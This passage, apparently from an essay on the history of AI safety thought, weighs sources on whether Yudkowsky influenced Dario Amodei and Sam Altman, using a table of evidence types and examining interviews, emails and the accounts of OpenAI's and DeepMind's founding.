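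The same goes for his dislike of science fiction. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024 that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Amodei listed things he wanted to avoid when writing about AI's benefits. One was "grandiosity", because he was "often turned off" by the way many public figures in AI risk talk about the future, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". Another was "sci-fi" baggage, meaning a tone that makes readers take the subject less seriously. He was not denying that the technologies are possible.

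He had long held this view. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* avoided extreme scenarios in 2016, long before FTX or Anthropic's share sale, so he did not adopt it to please investors. But restating an old argument in plainer terms makes its origin harder to see. A historian who searched his papers for Bostrom's paperclip example would conclude that he had hardly heard of Bostrom, but the 2013 transcript shows otherwise.

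### A rule for weighing the sources

When sources disagree, it is reasonable to trust them in roughly this order:

| Kind of source | Good evidence for | Weak evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Contemporary record | Dates, contact and what someone argued | Private beliefs, and anything nobody wrote down |
| Later statement against the speaker's interest | Debts and mistakes that the speaker might prefer to hide | Exact dates |
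| Later account that stays consistent | Motives, if the speaker gave the same account before gaining a reason to change it | Anything the speaker has merely repeated often |
| Second-hand profile | Leads, and facts that others can check | Motives |

Amodei told Patel in 2023 that he had read Yudkowsky by about 2005. This was a statement against interest, because FTX had collapsed, rivals were calling people like him doomers, and it would have served him better to say he had worked everything out by himself. His account of his aversion to speculative language is consistent between 2016 and 2024.

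The podcast interview shows how second-hand testimony can go wrong. The interviewer, Alex Kantrowitz, had spoken to more than two dozen people for a profile of Amodei. One who knew him well had said that he wouldn't watch *Game of Thrones* because it did nothing to increase his impact on the world. Amodei confirmed that he had avoided the show, but said he did so because it was so negative, with characters who leave everyone worse off. If we believe Amodei, the person had misunderstood his reason.

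Contemporary records are not always more reliable than later accounts, because people also had incentives at the time. Someone who emails a billionaire asking for help, for example, chooses what to emphasise. A document that doesn't mention Yudkowsky counts against his influence only if its writer would have had some reason to mention him.

### Was Yudkowsky "critical" to OpenAI?

Altman's claim about the founding of OpenAI is a good test because the sources support different conclusions. The best contemporary record is his May 2015 email to Musk about getting to AI before Google, but he had reason to stress Google because he wanted Musk's support. This is less of a concern with his blog posts from early that year, which he published before he proposed the laboratory. They show that he admired Bostrom's book and had consulted MIRI's director, but not that Yudkowsky affected his decision.

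Altman had little to lose by sharing credit with Yudkowsky, one of his harshest critics, in the 2023 post. ChatGPT had just made OpenAI famous, and the credit made Yudkowsky look partly responsible for the company. The post is therefore weaker evidence than a real statement against interest would be. If Yudkowsky himself said that he had helped to cause OpenAI, that would be stronger evidence, because he thinks its launch was a catastrophe. A sympathiser's recollection that he has admitted it is weaker evidence than his own words would be.

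Altman's later account emphasizes his isolation. Fortune (2025) quotes him telling Bloomberg that "it's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014" and that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort. This doesn't contradict his earlier account, since he could have been unusual among investors and still have got the idea from Yudkowsky. But he was overstating his isolation, given that Google bought DeepMind in January 2014.

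Hagey's second-hand account plausibly connects Yudkowsky to OpenAI. She reports that he helped DeepMind's founders reach Thiel, and that Thiel and Altman later talked about DeepMind's progress. If those talks encouraged Altman to start a rival, Yudkowsky contributed to OpenAI's founding, though perhaps only by helping to create the competitor its founders feared. DeepMind might have found other money without him, but Tallinn, another early investor, had also become interested in AI risk through the Singularity Institute.

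"Critical" is therefore defensible if it means that OpenAI might not have started in 2015 without DeepMind, and that DeepMind might not have found its first backers without Yudkowsky. This could be true even if Altman didn't share Yudkowsky's fear, since an entrepreneur can copy a promising rival without worrying about extinction. What Altman wrote in early 2015 is better evidence about that fear, and the author he recommended then was Bostrom.
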